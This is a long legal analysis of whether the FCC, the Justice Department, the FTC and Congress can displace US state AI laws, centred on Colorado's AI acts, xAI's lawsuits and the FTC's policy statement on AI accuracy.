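The FCC also has not adopted the federal disclosure standard for AI models that the December order told Carr to consider. Carr told a Senate committee on December 17, 2025, "We're going to initiate a proceeding," and said the agency was "open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). At the same hearing, Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, called the FCC's authority to preempt state AI laws "very dubious."

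Carr does not appear to have opened the proceeding. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) notes that his deadline runs from the Commerce Department's long-delayed list of state laws. The FCC's August agenda doesn't mention a disclosure standard, but it covers only rules likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses. In late November, Broadband Breakfast described the main attempts to override state AI laws and named no FCC action.

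The FCC would find a disclosure standard harder to defend than preemption under Section 253, because that section lets it remove state barriers but not write new duties for AI developers. The FCC sometimes claims "ancillary authority" to regulate matters related to its main responsibilities. But in 2005 the D.C. Circuit struck down the agency's rules against copying digital television broadcasts because they seemed "ancillary to nothing" and had no apparent basis in a statute.

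Rules for AI developers would face the same objection. If the FCC has no authority to require safety disclosures itself, then under *Mozilla* it can't stop California from requiring them through SB 53.

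## Whether the Justice Department can have state AI laws struck down

The Justice Department asks judges to strike down state AI laws, a job President Trump gave to its AI Litigation Task Force in the December order. It doesn't need the kind of authority the FCC lacks, because it isn't trying to write rules for AI. As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have struck down a state AI law in a case the department brought or joined.

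### How a constitutional ruling differs from preemption

Even if EPIC is right about preemption, courts can still strike down a state law that violates the Constitution itself. If a state made it illegal for a chatbot to criticize the governor, a judge would strike down the law under the First Amendment even if Congress had never regulated chatbots.

If the Justice Department persuaded a court to strike down a state AI law, that would not prove EPIC wrong, because the department can only ask for a ruling and the judge would be applying a limit that already bound the state.

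Whether Congress could revive a state law after such a ruling depends on which part of the Constitution the law violated. It could not revive a law that violated free speech or equal protection, because Congress must respect those rights too. If the law was struck down under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden interstate trade, Congress could pass a statute permitting it.

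### Whether the United States can sue a state

Butler wrote in December 2025 that the United States has neither standing nor a cause of action to challenge existing state laws. Standing requires an injury that a court can remedy, and a cause of action is a legal right to bring a particular kind of suit.

Butler's claim is too broad as a general rule, because the federal government has often sued states over their laws. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Obama administration challenged four parts of an Arizona immigration law, and the Supreme Court found three of them preempted. In 2018 the first Trump administration sued California over three laws limiting cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Ninth Circuit left most of the disputed provisions in force in *United States v. California* (2019), but it did so on the merits, not because the United States had no right to sue.

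In both cases, though, the government was defending federal immigration statutes and the work of federal officers. It has no comparable AI statute to defend. The cases would help the department if it claimed that some existing federal law preempted a state AI law, but much less if it relied on the Constitution alone.

The department's best precedent for a claim about interstate commerce may be *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the government seek a court order against railroad strikers without a statute authorizing the suit. But the strikers were physically blocking trains and the mail, and a California rule requiring AI developers to publish a safety framework obstructs commerce much less obviously.

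Butler's claim is strongest for equal protection. In 1979 the Justice Department sued Philadelphia, alleging that its police systematically violated residents' constitutional rights. The Third Circuit threw out the case because no statute authorized it, noting that Congress had refused in 1957, 1960 and 1964 to give the Attorney General general power to bring such suits. Congress did grant a right to join an equal-protection case that someone else had started, in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Third Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in Colorado, but its reasoning would be a serious obstacle to a suit by the department alone.

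The current administration evidently disagrees with Butler about its powers. CBS News' *Justice Department sues Virginia, California over gun laws* reports direct suits based on the Second Amendment, and Law360's *DOJ Sues DC, 3 More States Over Immigrant In-State Tuition* counts department challenges to more than two dozen state tuition laws. These filings show what the department thinks it can do, but a court's agreement would be stronger evidence of its powers.

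Butler's prediction has held up better than his legal claim. He expected the department to join companies' lawsuits, as it had in a case over California's emissions standards, and four months later it joined one in Colorado. It does not appear to have sued any state on its own over an AI law, so no court has had to decide whether it could.

### What Colorado's 2024 act required

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Its central term, "algorithmic discrimination," meant unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavored people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. An AI system can have such an impact even if no one intends it and the system has no data on anyone's race or sex.

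Developers had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and to disclose how they evaluated and reduced those risks. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy, assess each system's impact every year, and tell consumers when a system helped to make a decision about them. The definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted AI that a company used to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

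*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) notes that Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser shared Governor Polis's reservations about the act. When xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, legislators had already postponed the act's start date from February to June 30 of that year.

### xAI's First Amendment claims

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* opens by describing AI systems as "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression." The company treats the answers of its chatbot, Grok, as speech, and it brought six constitutional claims, most prominently under the First Amendment.

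Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports xAI's argument that it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok so that its answers matched Colorado's view of fairness. xAI called this viewpoint discrimination and said the disclosure duties were compelled speech. It also said that terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague to give developers fair notice. A passage of the complaint quoted by Fox News accuses the state of separating discrimination "that Colorado disfavors" from discrimination "that Colorado favors."

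The act would have affected Grok less than this implies. Its duties would have mattered mainly when a lender, employer or similar business used Grok to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and not when the chatbot answered a question about history. States have long prohibited discrimination in those decisions, even though businesses announce them in words.

xAI still has a serious argument about any duty that reaches a model's answers in general. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive, and a developer makes somewhat similar choices when it trains a model. The claim about disclosure looks weaker. In December 2025 xAI sued over a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, and a district judge refused to block that law. According to Cooper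 and colleagues, xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in April.

### The Justice Department's equal-protection claim

The department asked to join the Colorado case on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. Colorado did not object. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Domenico relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the United States join an equal-protection case if the Attorney General certifies that it is "of general public importance". The acting Attorney General had certified this.

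Under the same statute, the certification entitles the department to "the same relief as if it had instituted the action," not just a chance to offer its opinion. In a 1976 school desegregation case from Pasadena, the Supreme Court held that the department's presence kept the case alive after the original students had graduated. The department could therefore probably continue the Colorado case even if xAI settled, but it needed xAI or another plaintiff to sue first.

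The statute probably also explains why the department's complaint argued only equal protection, although xAI had raised free speech, interstate commerce and vagueness. Its two claims were that the act compelled discrimination and that the act authorized discrimination.

To illustrate the reasoning behind the first, suppose an employer uses AI to choose 60 people to interview from 100 men and 100 women. The system isn't given anyone's sex, but it picks 40 men and 20 women. Because the act covered unlawful impact as well as treatment, the employer worries that those figures could make it liable. The employer adjusts the system until it picks 30 of each, and ten men lose interviews because of their sex.

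The department says Colorado is responsible for that result because it pressured the employer into producing it. In the department's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance." A state needs an unusually strong justification to discriminate by race or sex, and the department says Colorado had none.

The weak step in the argument is the employer's decision to adjust the numbers directly. The department said the act imposed liability based on "statistics alone", but the act covered only unlawful impact and required only reasonable care. The employer could instead have looked for the cause of the disparity. If the system penalized employment gaps, which more women have because of child care, and those gaps did not predict performance, the employer could stop counting them for everyone. No applicant's score would then depend on sex. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit upheld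 a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which challengers said the school had adopted to change the racial makeup of its classes.

The department's theory would also threaten federal law. The Supreme Court has recognized claims of discriminatory impact in employment since 1971, and Congress wrote them into statute in 1991. If the Constitution bars Colorado from making employers consider unequal results, it is hard to see why it would allow Congress to do so.

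Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the Court would eventually have to decide whether such laws are consistent with equal protection. The Court has since become more hostile to racial preferences, and in 2023 it struck down race-conscious college admissions. The theory is therefore serious, but a trial judge would have to go beyond existing precedent to accept it.

The department's second claim concerned the exemption for diversity. The exemption's wording helped the department, because since the 2023 decision a state can hardly defend racial classifications as a way to "redress historical discrimination." But the exemption covered widening the applicant pool, for example by advertising jobs at a women's college, which differs from choosing among applicants. It also did not excuse anyone from other civil rights laws. Even if the department had won on this claim, a judge might have struck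 down only the exemption.

### The law that replaced it

Colorado replaced the act before any judge considered these arguments. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) dates the replacement, SB 26-189, to May 14. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares the two laws.

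| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Any automated technology that uses personal data and materially influences an important decision |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty, but existing anti-discrimination laws apply |
| Deployer's duties before a decision | Risk policy, impact assessment and notice | Notice |
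| Consumer's rights after a bad outcome | Explanation, correction of data, and an appeal with human review where feasible | Explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new law covers more kinds of technology, including simple scoring tools, though it requires less of the companies that use them. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, limitations and categories of training data, but they no longer have to supply documentation on the risk of algorithmic discrimination. A violation can cost up to $20,000.

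Suppose a bank in Denver uses software to deny a woman a loan. Under SB 26-189, the bank must tell her beforehand that it uses the software and explain afterward what part the software played. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that she can have a wrong income figure corrected but can't demand a change to the score itself. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Under the 2024 act, the bank would have had to check for discrimination before denying anyone a loan, but now it doesn't have to. If the software denies women loans more often than men, she may never find out.

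EPIC had already criticized the new law for dropping the assessment and the duty to avoid discrimination. In October, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, commented on the rules that Weiser's department was drafting to implement the law. They called the draft a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to evade their duties. Kara Williams, an EPIC lawyer, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

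The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made nearly the opposite complaint. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) said that parts of the draft went beyond the statute and were unworkable. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules before the new duties took effect. Colorado had offered only an assurance that its attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations."

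The lawsuit added pressure for the change, but it was probably not the main reason. By mid-October 2025, before both the December order and xAI's complaint, Polis had convened a group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and others to renegotiate the act.

### Why no judge has ruled on the merits

On April 27, three days after the department joined the case, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung put it on hold. Colorado and the plaintiffs had agreed to the pause, and Chung did not consider whether the act was constitutional. As of mid-November 2026, the docket showed no ruling on that question.

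Chung's order still applies now that SB 26-189 has replaced SB 24-205, because it bars Weiser from starting enforcement, or even an investigation, under SB 24-205 or any replacement passed in the same session. It covers every violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to one company.

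xAI must file its request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. At the October hearing, the rules were still in draft. If Colorado adopted them on December 15, xAI would have until January 12. If the judge then ruled on June 1, 2027, Weiser's successor could act only on violations after June 15. Companies would have a duty to comply from January 1, but on a literal reading of the order, Colorado could not punish them for the first five and a half months.

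Both plaintiffs will probably have to rewrite their complaints. The department's first claim attacked a duty that no longer exists, and the diversity exemption was part of a definition that Colorado has dropped. The department could argue that the new law still pressures developers to change their models' answers, and the FTC has raised a similar objection. But SB 26-189 mostly applies anti-discrimination laws that Colorado already had, so this argument would come close to attacking those laws.

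### The dormant Commerce Clause

Trump's December order lists interstate commerce first among the task force's grounds for suing. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not unduly obstruct that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The clearest violation is protectionism. If Texas taxed only AI models that came from California, a court would almost certainly strike down the tax. The main state AI laws don't single out companies from other states. California's SB 53, for example, burdens many of California's own companies.

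A challenger can also argue that a state is regulating conduct outside its borders, or that a law fails the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) because its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. xAI made both arguments against Colorado's 2024 act. It said the act applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and that compliance could require retraining models for the whole country.

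*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened the argument about conduct outside the state. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small spaces. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork but produce almost none of it, so nearly all the compliance costs fell on farmers elsewhere. The farmers said it was impractical to separate pork for California from the rest, much as AI developers say they can't train a separate model for each state.

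All nine justices refused to strike down a law merely because it in practice controlled business outside the state. This largely answers the legal complaint that California sets AI policy for the country. A state may set conditions on what companies sell there, even if the companies find it easier to follow those conditions everywhere. It would be different if Colorado tried to punish a Texas lender for denying a Texan a loan, because the Court did not approve laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside a state.

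The ruling left more room for the *Pike* argument. The farmers lost, five to four, but six justices kept the balancing test. Five justices thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against them because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against a moral interest in treating animals humanely. The benefits of an AI law that prevents fraud or wrongful loan refusals are easier for a judge to measure, which could help either side.

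A developer would therefore need good evidence of its costs. If it could prove that it had to retrain a model nationwide, it might have a serious case against a law with few benefits. An excessive burden would be harder to show for SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information about their safety practices.

The department would also have to show that it can bring such a claim. Mondaq's *White House Issues One Rule Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* notes that private companies, and occasionally states, have traditionally brought these cases after suffering economic harm. In Colorado, the department left the argument to xAI.

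### Minnesota and the rest of the task force's record

The Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026, less than a month after the December order. The Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) makes the Attorney General or a designee the task force's chair. Members come from the department's senior offices, the Civil Division, and the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government before the Supreme Court.

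It is hard to tell what the task force has done. The department's complaint in Colorado cited the administration's AI policy, but Cooper and colleagues point out that its press statement did not mention the task force. The department filed the complaint without waiting for the Commerce Department's overdue list of onerous laws. It did not need the list to find Colorado's act, because Trump had singled it out in the December order.

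In November 2026 the department created another AI task force with a different job, which is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

The department's only other known court action against a state AI law came in Minnesota, again in support of xAI. Minnesota had voted almost unanimously to ban AI "nudification" technology, which produces realistic nude images of real people. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law restricted too much speech.

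This time the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views on a case without becoming a party. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department invoked the December order in the August filing and argued that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts was broader than the federal one. It said the ban would cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

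That example somewhat supports xAI's claim that the law covers too much speech. The department's other warning, that excessive state measures could harm national and economic security, is a policy complaint and gives a judge no reason to strike down a law. The filing also fits poorly with the White House's promise not to target state laws that protect consumers and children. Raw Story cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

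Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the Minnesota law, on July 31 and September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that his main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. He also found that xAI faced no irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favored the state. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes Frank calling the law a "direct response to the unique harms" of the technology. Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day.

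## Whether the Federal Trade Commission can preempt state AI laws

The FTC has clearer authority over AI companies than the FCC does, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it act against almost any business that misleads its customers. On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the FTC issued the proposed policy statement that President Trump had ordered in December. In it, the commission argued that Section 5 also displaces some state AI laws. The FTC (2026) reported a vote of 2 to 0. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the commission had no members from the opposing party by then.

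### From marketing claims to preemption

Under the test the FTC set out in 1983, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The test is easiest to apply to specific claims. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, mentions claims that an AI product can replace a lawyer or detect weapons (Sayyed, 2026, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*).

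The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the test to how developers train their models. The FTC begins by arguing that AI companies have told users, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems aim for the best output possible, and it quotes marketing slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket." The FTC says users believe this, citing one developer's finding that more than 90 percent of the time, users accept its answers without checking them.

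A company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal therefore misleads its users. The FTC's example is a model trained to distort facts in order to correct what its developer sees as "historical injustices." The company's motive makes no difference, even if it wants to comply with state law.

The FTC says a state law that requires an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. It admits that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law" but argues that state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Moriarty, who advised the previous FTC chair, Lina Khan, notes that the FTC avoids saying that any actual state law conflicts with Section 5.

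Colorado is the main example. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC objects even to the state's narrower replacement law, because developers might still be liable for discrimination their customers cause. To reduce that risk, a developer might alter its model's answers without telling anyone.

The FTC accepts that ordinary AI mistakes, often called hallucinations, are not deceptive in themselves. It also says a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them what its model is designed to do, as long as the disclosure is prominent and persistent rather than buried in the terms of service.

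### A hiring model in Colorado

Suppose a vendor sells hiring software to a furniture chain in Denver and advertises that the software ranks applicants only by predicted sales. In tests, the software recommends half of the applicants under 40 but only a quarter of the older ones. The vendor worries about a discrimination claim in Colorado, so it retrains the model to bring the two rates closer. The applicants the model now recommends would sell 2 percent less on average than those it recommended before. The vendor doesn't change its advertisement.

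The chain can fairly complain that it paid for a ranking based only on predicted sales and got one that also serves another goal. The vendor's claim was specific and is now false, and a store would care about lost sales. The FTC could reasonably call this deceptive, and the vendor could not use Colorado's law as a defense.

But the deception is in the advertisement, which Colorado did not tell the vendor to keep. Colorado's new law instead requires developers to tell their business customers about a system's intended uses and limitations.

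The vendor could solve the problem by advertising that the software "ranks applicants by predicted sales while limiting differences between age groups." If the FTC thought applicants should know too, the chain could add the same information to the notice that Colorado already requires. The vendor could then keep the adjusted model and comply with both laws. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, reads the FTC's passage on disclosure as offering this solution. Sayyed, who supports much of the statement's approach to deception, says this solution defeats the claim that the laws conflict.

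The adjustment might even make the software more accurate. Suppose the vendor had trained the model on past managers' hiring decisions rather than on employees' sales, and those managers had avoided older applicants. Correcting for that bias would improve the sales predictions and make the original advertisement more truthful.

The attorneys general of 20 states, including Colorado, and the District of Columbia made this point in comments led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026). They argued that training data contains biases and that responsible companies correct those biases to make their products more accurate. Their examples included a company that settled a federal case for $365,000 after its hiring software automatically rejected applicants above a certain age.

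Some of the changes companies make to comply with the law reduce accuracy, as the 2 percent loss in the first version of the example shows, so the attorneys general go too far in saying that none do. The FTC makes the opposite mistake when it assumes that complying with an anti-discrimination law must reduce accuracy.

### Whether AI companies promise neutral answers

The FTC's theory is harder to apply to general chatbots than to the hiring vendor, which made a specific promise, because chatbot companies mostly have not put into words the promise the theory depends on. Under the 1983 policy, the FTC needs evidence, such as a survey, of how consumers understand an implied claim, unless the meaning is clear from the claim itself. Sayyed objects that the FTC instead inferred one promise for the whole industry from several companies' slogans. Many of these slogans are what lawyers call puffery,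 vague boasts that reasonable people don't take literally.

The 90 percent figure doesn't show that consumers expect developers to pursue accuracy alone. People may accept a chatbot's answers while assuming that its developer balanced accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The FTC concedes that AI systems often have several objectives and that consumers often expect this.

ICLE adds that the major developers warn users about errors. OpenAI, for example, says that accuracy "will never reach 100%." These warnings are a good answer to the claim that companies promise perfection, but a weaker one to the FTC, because users can't learn from a warning about mistakes that a chatbot's developer deliberately steers some answers.

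The FTC's exceptions are a bigger problem for its theory. It exempts limits that a developer imposes for cybersecurity and a chatbot's refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Yet an undisclosed limit of either kind also steers a user away from what she asked for. If the FTC thinks consumers expect companies to impose those limits, it needs evidence that consumers don't also expect companies to comply with anti-discrimination laws.

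The FTC's examples of improper steering all concern left-wing goals. Sayyed warns that this selectivity could provoke a First Amendment challenge, because it suggests the FTC is using deception law to police the viewpoints in a model's answers. Requiring a company to adopt the government's description of its choices as "ideological" would be much harder to defend than requiring it to state accurate facts about its model.

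### EPIC's comments and the unfairness test

EPIC makes three main legal arguments in its July 31 comments. In the broadest, it applies its usual point about Congress to the FTC, arguing that the agency can't preempt state AI laws with a policy statement.

EPIC is right about the policy statement, but the FTC can respond that Section 5 itself displaces the state laws and that the statement merely explains how. Congress enacted Section 5, so EPIC still has to show that the state laws do not conflict with Section 5.

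EPIC's second argument is that a reasonable consumer expects companies to follow the law, including state civil rights laws, so a company does not deceive anyone by following it. The attorneys general agree. The argument is persuasive against the idea that people are surprised to learn that a hiring tool obeys anti-discrimination law.

It works less well for specific claims. The furniture chain may expect its vendor to obey Colorado law without realizing that this has changed the ranking. A user in Texas may not expect Colorado's law to affect a chatbot's answers. EPIC cites a poll in which 75 percent of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. But the poll shows what people want the law to require, not what they think companies already do. EPIC's evidence has much the same weakness as the FTC's 90 percent figure.

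EPIC also goes too far when it says that compliance with state AI laws "cannot constitute" a violation of Section 5. A company can comply with a state law and still lie about its product. In *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), the Seventh Circuit let the FTC act against a catalog retailer that sued distant customers in Illinois courts, even assuming that Illinois law allowed the suits. Sayyed suggests that the FTC replace its preemption argument with the narrower point that obeying a state law is no defense to deception.

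EPIC's third argument turns Section 5 against the FTC. The section also bans unfair practices, which are those that:

- cause or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- cause harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid;
- do not bring benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh the harm.

EPIC argues that algorithmic discrimination meets all three conditions. A person who loses a job or an apartment suffers a substantial injury and usually can't choose the software that screens applicants. EPIC sees no benefit that outweighs the harm. If EPIC is right, a company that stopped checking for discrimination to please the FTC could violate Section 5.

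The FTC took a similar view in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that injured consumers, "especially" Black, Asian, Latino and women consumers. It said Rite Aid had failed to test the accuracy of the system's matches. But Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on whether discrimination is unfair under Section 5. The harm also came from false matches, so a hiring model that correctly predicts applicants' sales but selects fewer older people would be a harder case.

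Courts may resist EPIC's theory. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not treat discrimination as an "unfair" practice under a statute whose test for unfairness is nearly identical to Section 5's. The FTC takes no position on unfairness in its proposed statement. EPIC's theory is plausible but unsettled, and it would help only state laws that prohibit conduct Section 5 also prohibits.

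### Impossibility and obstacle preemption

The attorneys general could be expected to defend their own states' laws, so ICLE's comments are more telling. ICLE wants a uniform federal AI policy but still rejects the FTC's theory of preemption. It says it knows of no state AI law, good or bad, that is impossible to follow while also complying with Section 5.

EPIC contrasts the FTC's theory with *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), where complying with both state and federal law really was impossible. State law required makers of generic drugs to give stronger warnings, but federal law required them to keep the same label as the brand-name drug. The makers could not change the label on their own, so the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claims against them. An AI developer, by contrast, is free to change how it describes its model.

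ICLE also rejects field preemption because state consumer protection laws have long operated alongside the FTC Act. TechFreedom (2026), another supporter of federal preemption, told the FTC in March that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law."

That leaves obstacle preemption, which doesn't require that it be impossible to comply with both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter outlines the most promising version of the argument, which is that state laws like Colorado's may make hidden changes more likely because they press developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully or apply consistently.

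A developer that fears liability under a state law for its customers' decisions might make hundreds of small adjustments to a model and change them with every update. It could struggle to write a warning about them that is specific enough to help users and short enough to read. It might also fear that a candid disclosure would become evidence against it in a discrimination case. The developer would then be tempted to say nothing, and the state law would have encouraged the deception that Congress wanted to prevent.

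The Supreme Court has accepted similar arguments. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver claimed that Honda should have put an airbag in her car. Honda could have installed one without breaking federal law, but the Court held that the claim was preempted because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, and the claim would have removed that choice. The FTC could therefore argue that a state AI law can be preempted even if disclosure would let companies comply with both state and federal law.

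But *Geier* involved a binding federal safety standard that deliberately gave carmakers a choice. Section 5 bans deception. It contains no policy that developers should leave their models' outputs unadjusted, and Colorado's law doesn't stop the FTC from suing a developer that deceives people.

A state law also cannot be preempted just because it gives companies a reason to lie. A state limit on emissions might make a car less powerful and tempt its manufacturer to hide the loss. The FTC could sue over a false claim about the car's power, but it would be strange to conclude that Section 5 had displaced the emissions limit. If it had, any state law that made a product worse in some respect would be at risk of preemption.

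The theory is also awkward for the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Moriarty reports that Ferguson called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

A state law could conflict with Section 5 if it required companies to lie. Suppose a state made lenders adjust their credit scores and also tell borrowers that the scores were unadjusted. Section 5 would probably displace at least the second requirement, because a lender could not obey it without deceiving people. The FTC is right about a law like that, but it hasn't identified any state law that does this.

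Some state laws may still violate free speech rights. The Cato Institute praised the FTC for drawing attention to state AI bills that would force companies to carry or censor speech. But whether such laws are constitutional is a separate question from preemption, and an FTC policy statement doesn't change the answer.

### The legal force of a policy statement

The Supreme Court has explained in two cases about drug warnings why the form of an agency's action matters. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) involved Diana Levine, a Vermont musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. A jury found the drug's warning inadequate, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written in the preamble to a 2006 regulation that federal law preempted lawsuits like hers.

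The Court ruled for Levine. It said that a regulation with the force of law can preempt a conflicting state requirement, but it refused to defer to the FDA's opinion in the preamble. The FDA had reversed its earlier position without giving states a chance to comment. The Court said the weight of such an opinion depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is.

The FTC did better than the FDA in one respect by publishing its view and taking comments for just over three weeks. But its explanation of preemption is brief and cites little relevant precedent, so a judge could give it almost no weight. ICLE calls it so short that it "may mislead regulated parties and courts."

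In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), patients said the maker of the osteoporosis drug Fosamax should have warned them about thigh fractures. Merck replied that the FDA would have rejected the warning. The Court held that only agency actions taken under authority delegated by Congress could establish such a conflict between federal and state law, so an informal sign of the FDA's view would not be enough. By the same reasoning, the FTC can't create a conflict with state law by declaring that one exists.

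The FTC can act with the force of law by winning an order against a particular company or by writing a rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act. Section 18 requires advance notice and informal hearings, and it allows courts to review the rule. Sayyed says the FTC can't use a policy statement in place of that process to bind a whole industry.

Even the FTC's rules have had mixed results against state law. In 1985 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that stopped lenders from using certain harsh collection methods, although some states allowed them. Lenders could comply with both laws by not using those methods. In 1990 the same court struck down a rule declaring certain state restrictions on optometrists unfair. It held that Congress had not authorized the FTC to treat state laws as unfair practices. The decisions suggest that the FTC can prohibit business conduct that states permit, but can't declare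 a state law itself a violation of Section 5.

In 2024 the FTC also tried to override conflicting state laws with a rule banning most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside, finding that Congress had not given the FTC power to write it. Ferguson had voted against the rule, and under his leadership the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The case concerned the FTC's power over unfair competition, not Section 18, but it shows how closely courts now examine the agency's authority.

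If the FTC wrote a Section 18 rule on AI, it could require developers to disclose how they steer their models. The rule would probably displace a state law that prohibited such disclosures. It would not displace Colorado's law, because a company could make the disclosure and still check its software for discrimination.

It is unclear whether the FTC has adopted a final version of the policy statement since comments closed on July 31. A final version would give companies a better idea of whom the FTC plans to sue, but it still would not bind states or courts.

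Companies may change their behavior anyway. Arnold & Porter warns that the FTC's theory creates risk for developers and for businesses that adapt a model for their own customers. EPIC accuses the FTC of using this threat to discourage companies from obeying state laws.

Ignoring Colorado's law for this reason would make little sense, though, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, while Colorado can impose penalties once it begins enforcing its law. A clear disclosure would also usually cost less than a legal dispute with either government.

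## How far Congress should displace state AI laws

Everyone in this dispute accepts that Congress could displace state AI laws by statute. They disagree about how many it should displace and whether states could still require more than the federal rules do. The moratorium that failed in 2025 and the White House framework of March 2026 would both have replaced state laws with little federal regulation. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would add more federal regulation by giving the largest AI developers safety duties, and it would stop states from adding their own on the same subjects.

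### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's subjects, from AI literacy to international standards, and its rules for frontier developers on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification.

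The draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could neither write nor enforce such laws in that time, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* notes, so the bar would have covered laws already in force. It might also have covered laws unrelated to catastrophes, such as a duty to test a hiring model for bias before selling it. The draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," a critic wrote in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

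Seven weeks later the two sponsors and two more members of each party introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would displace fewer kinds of state law than the draft, but it has no expiry date.

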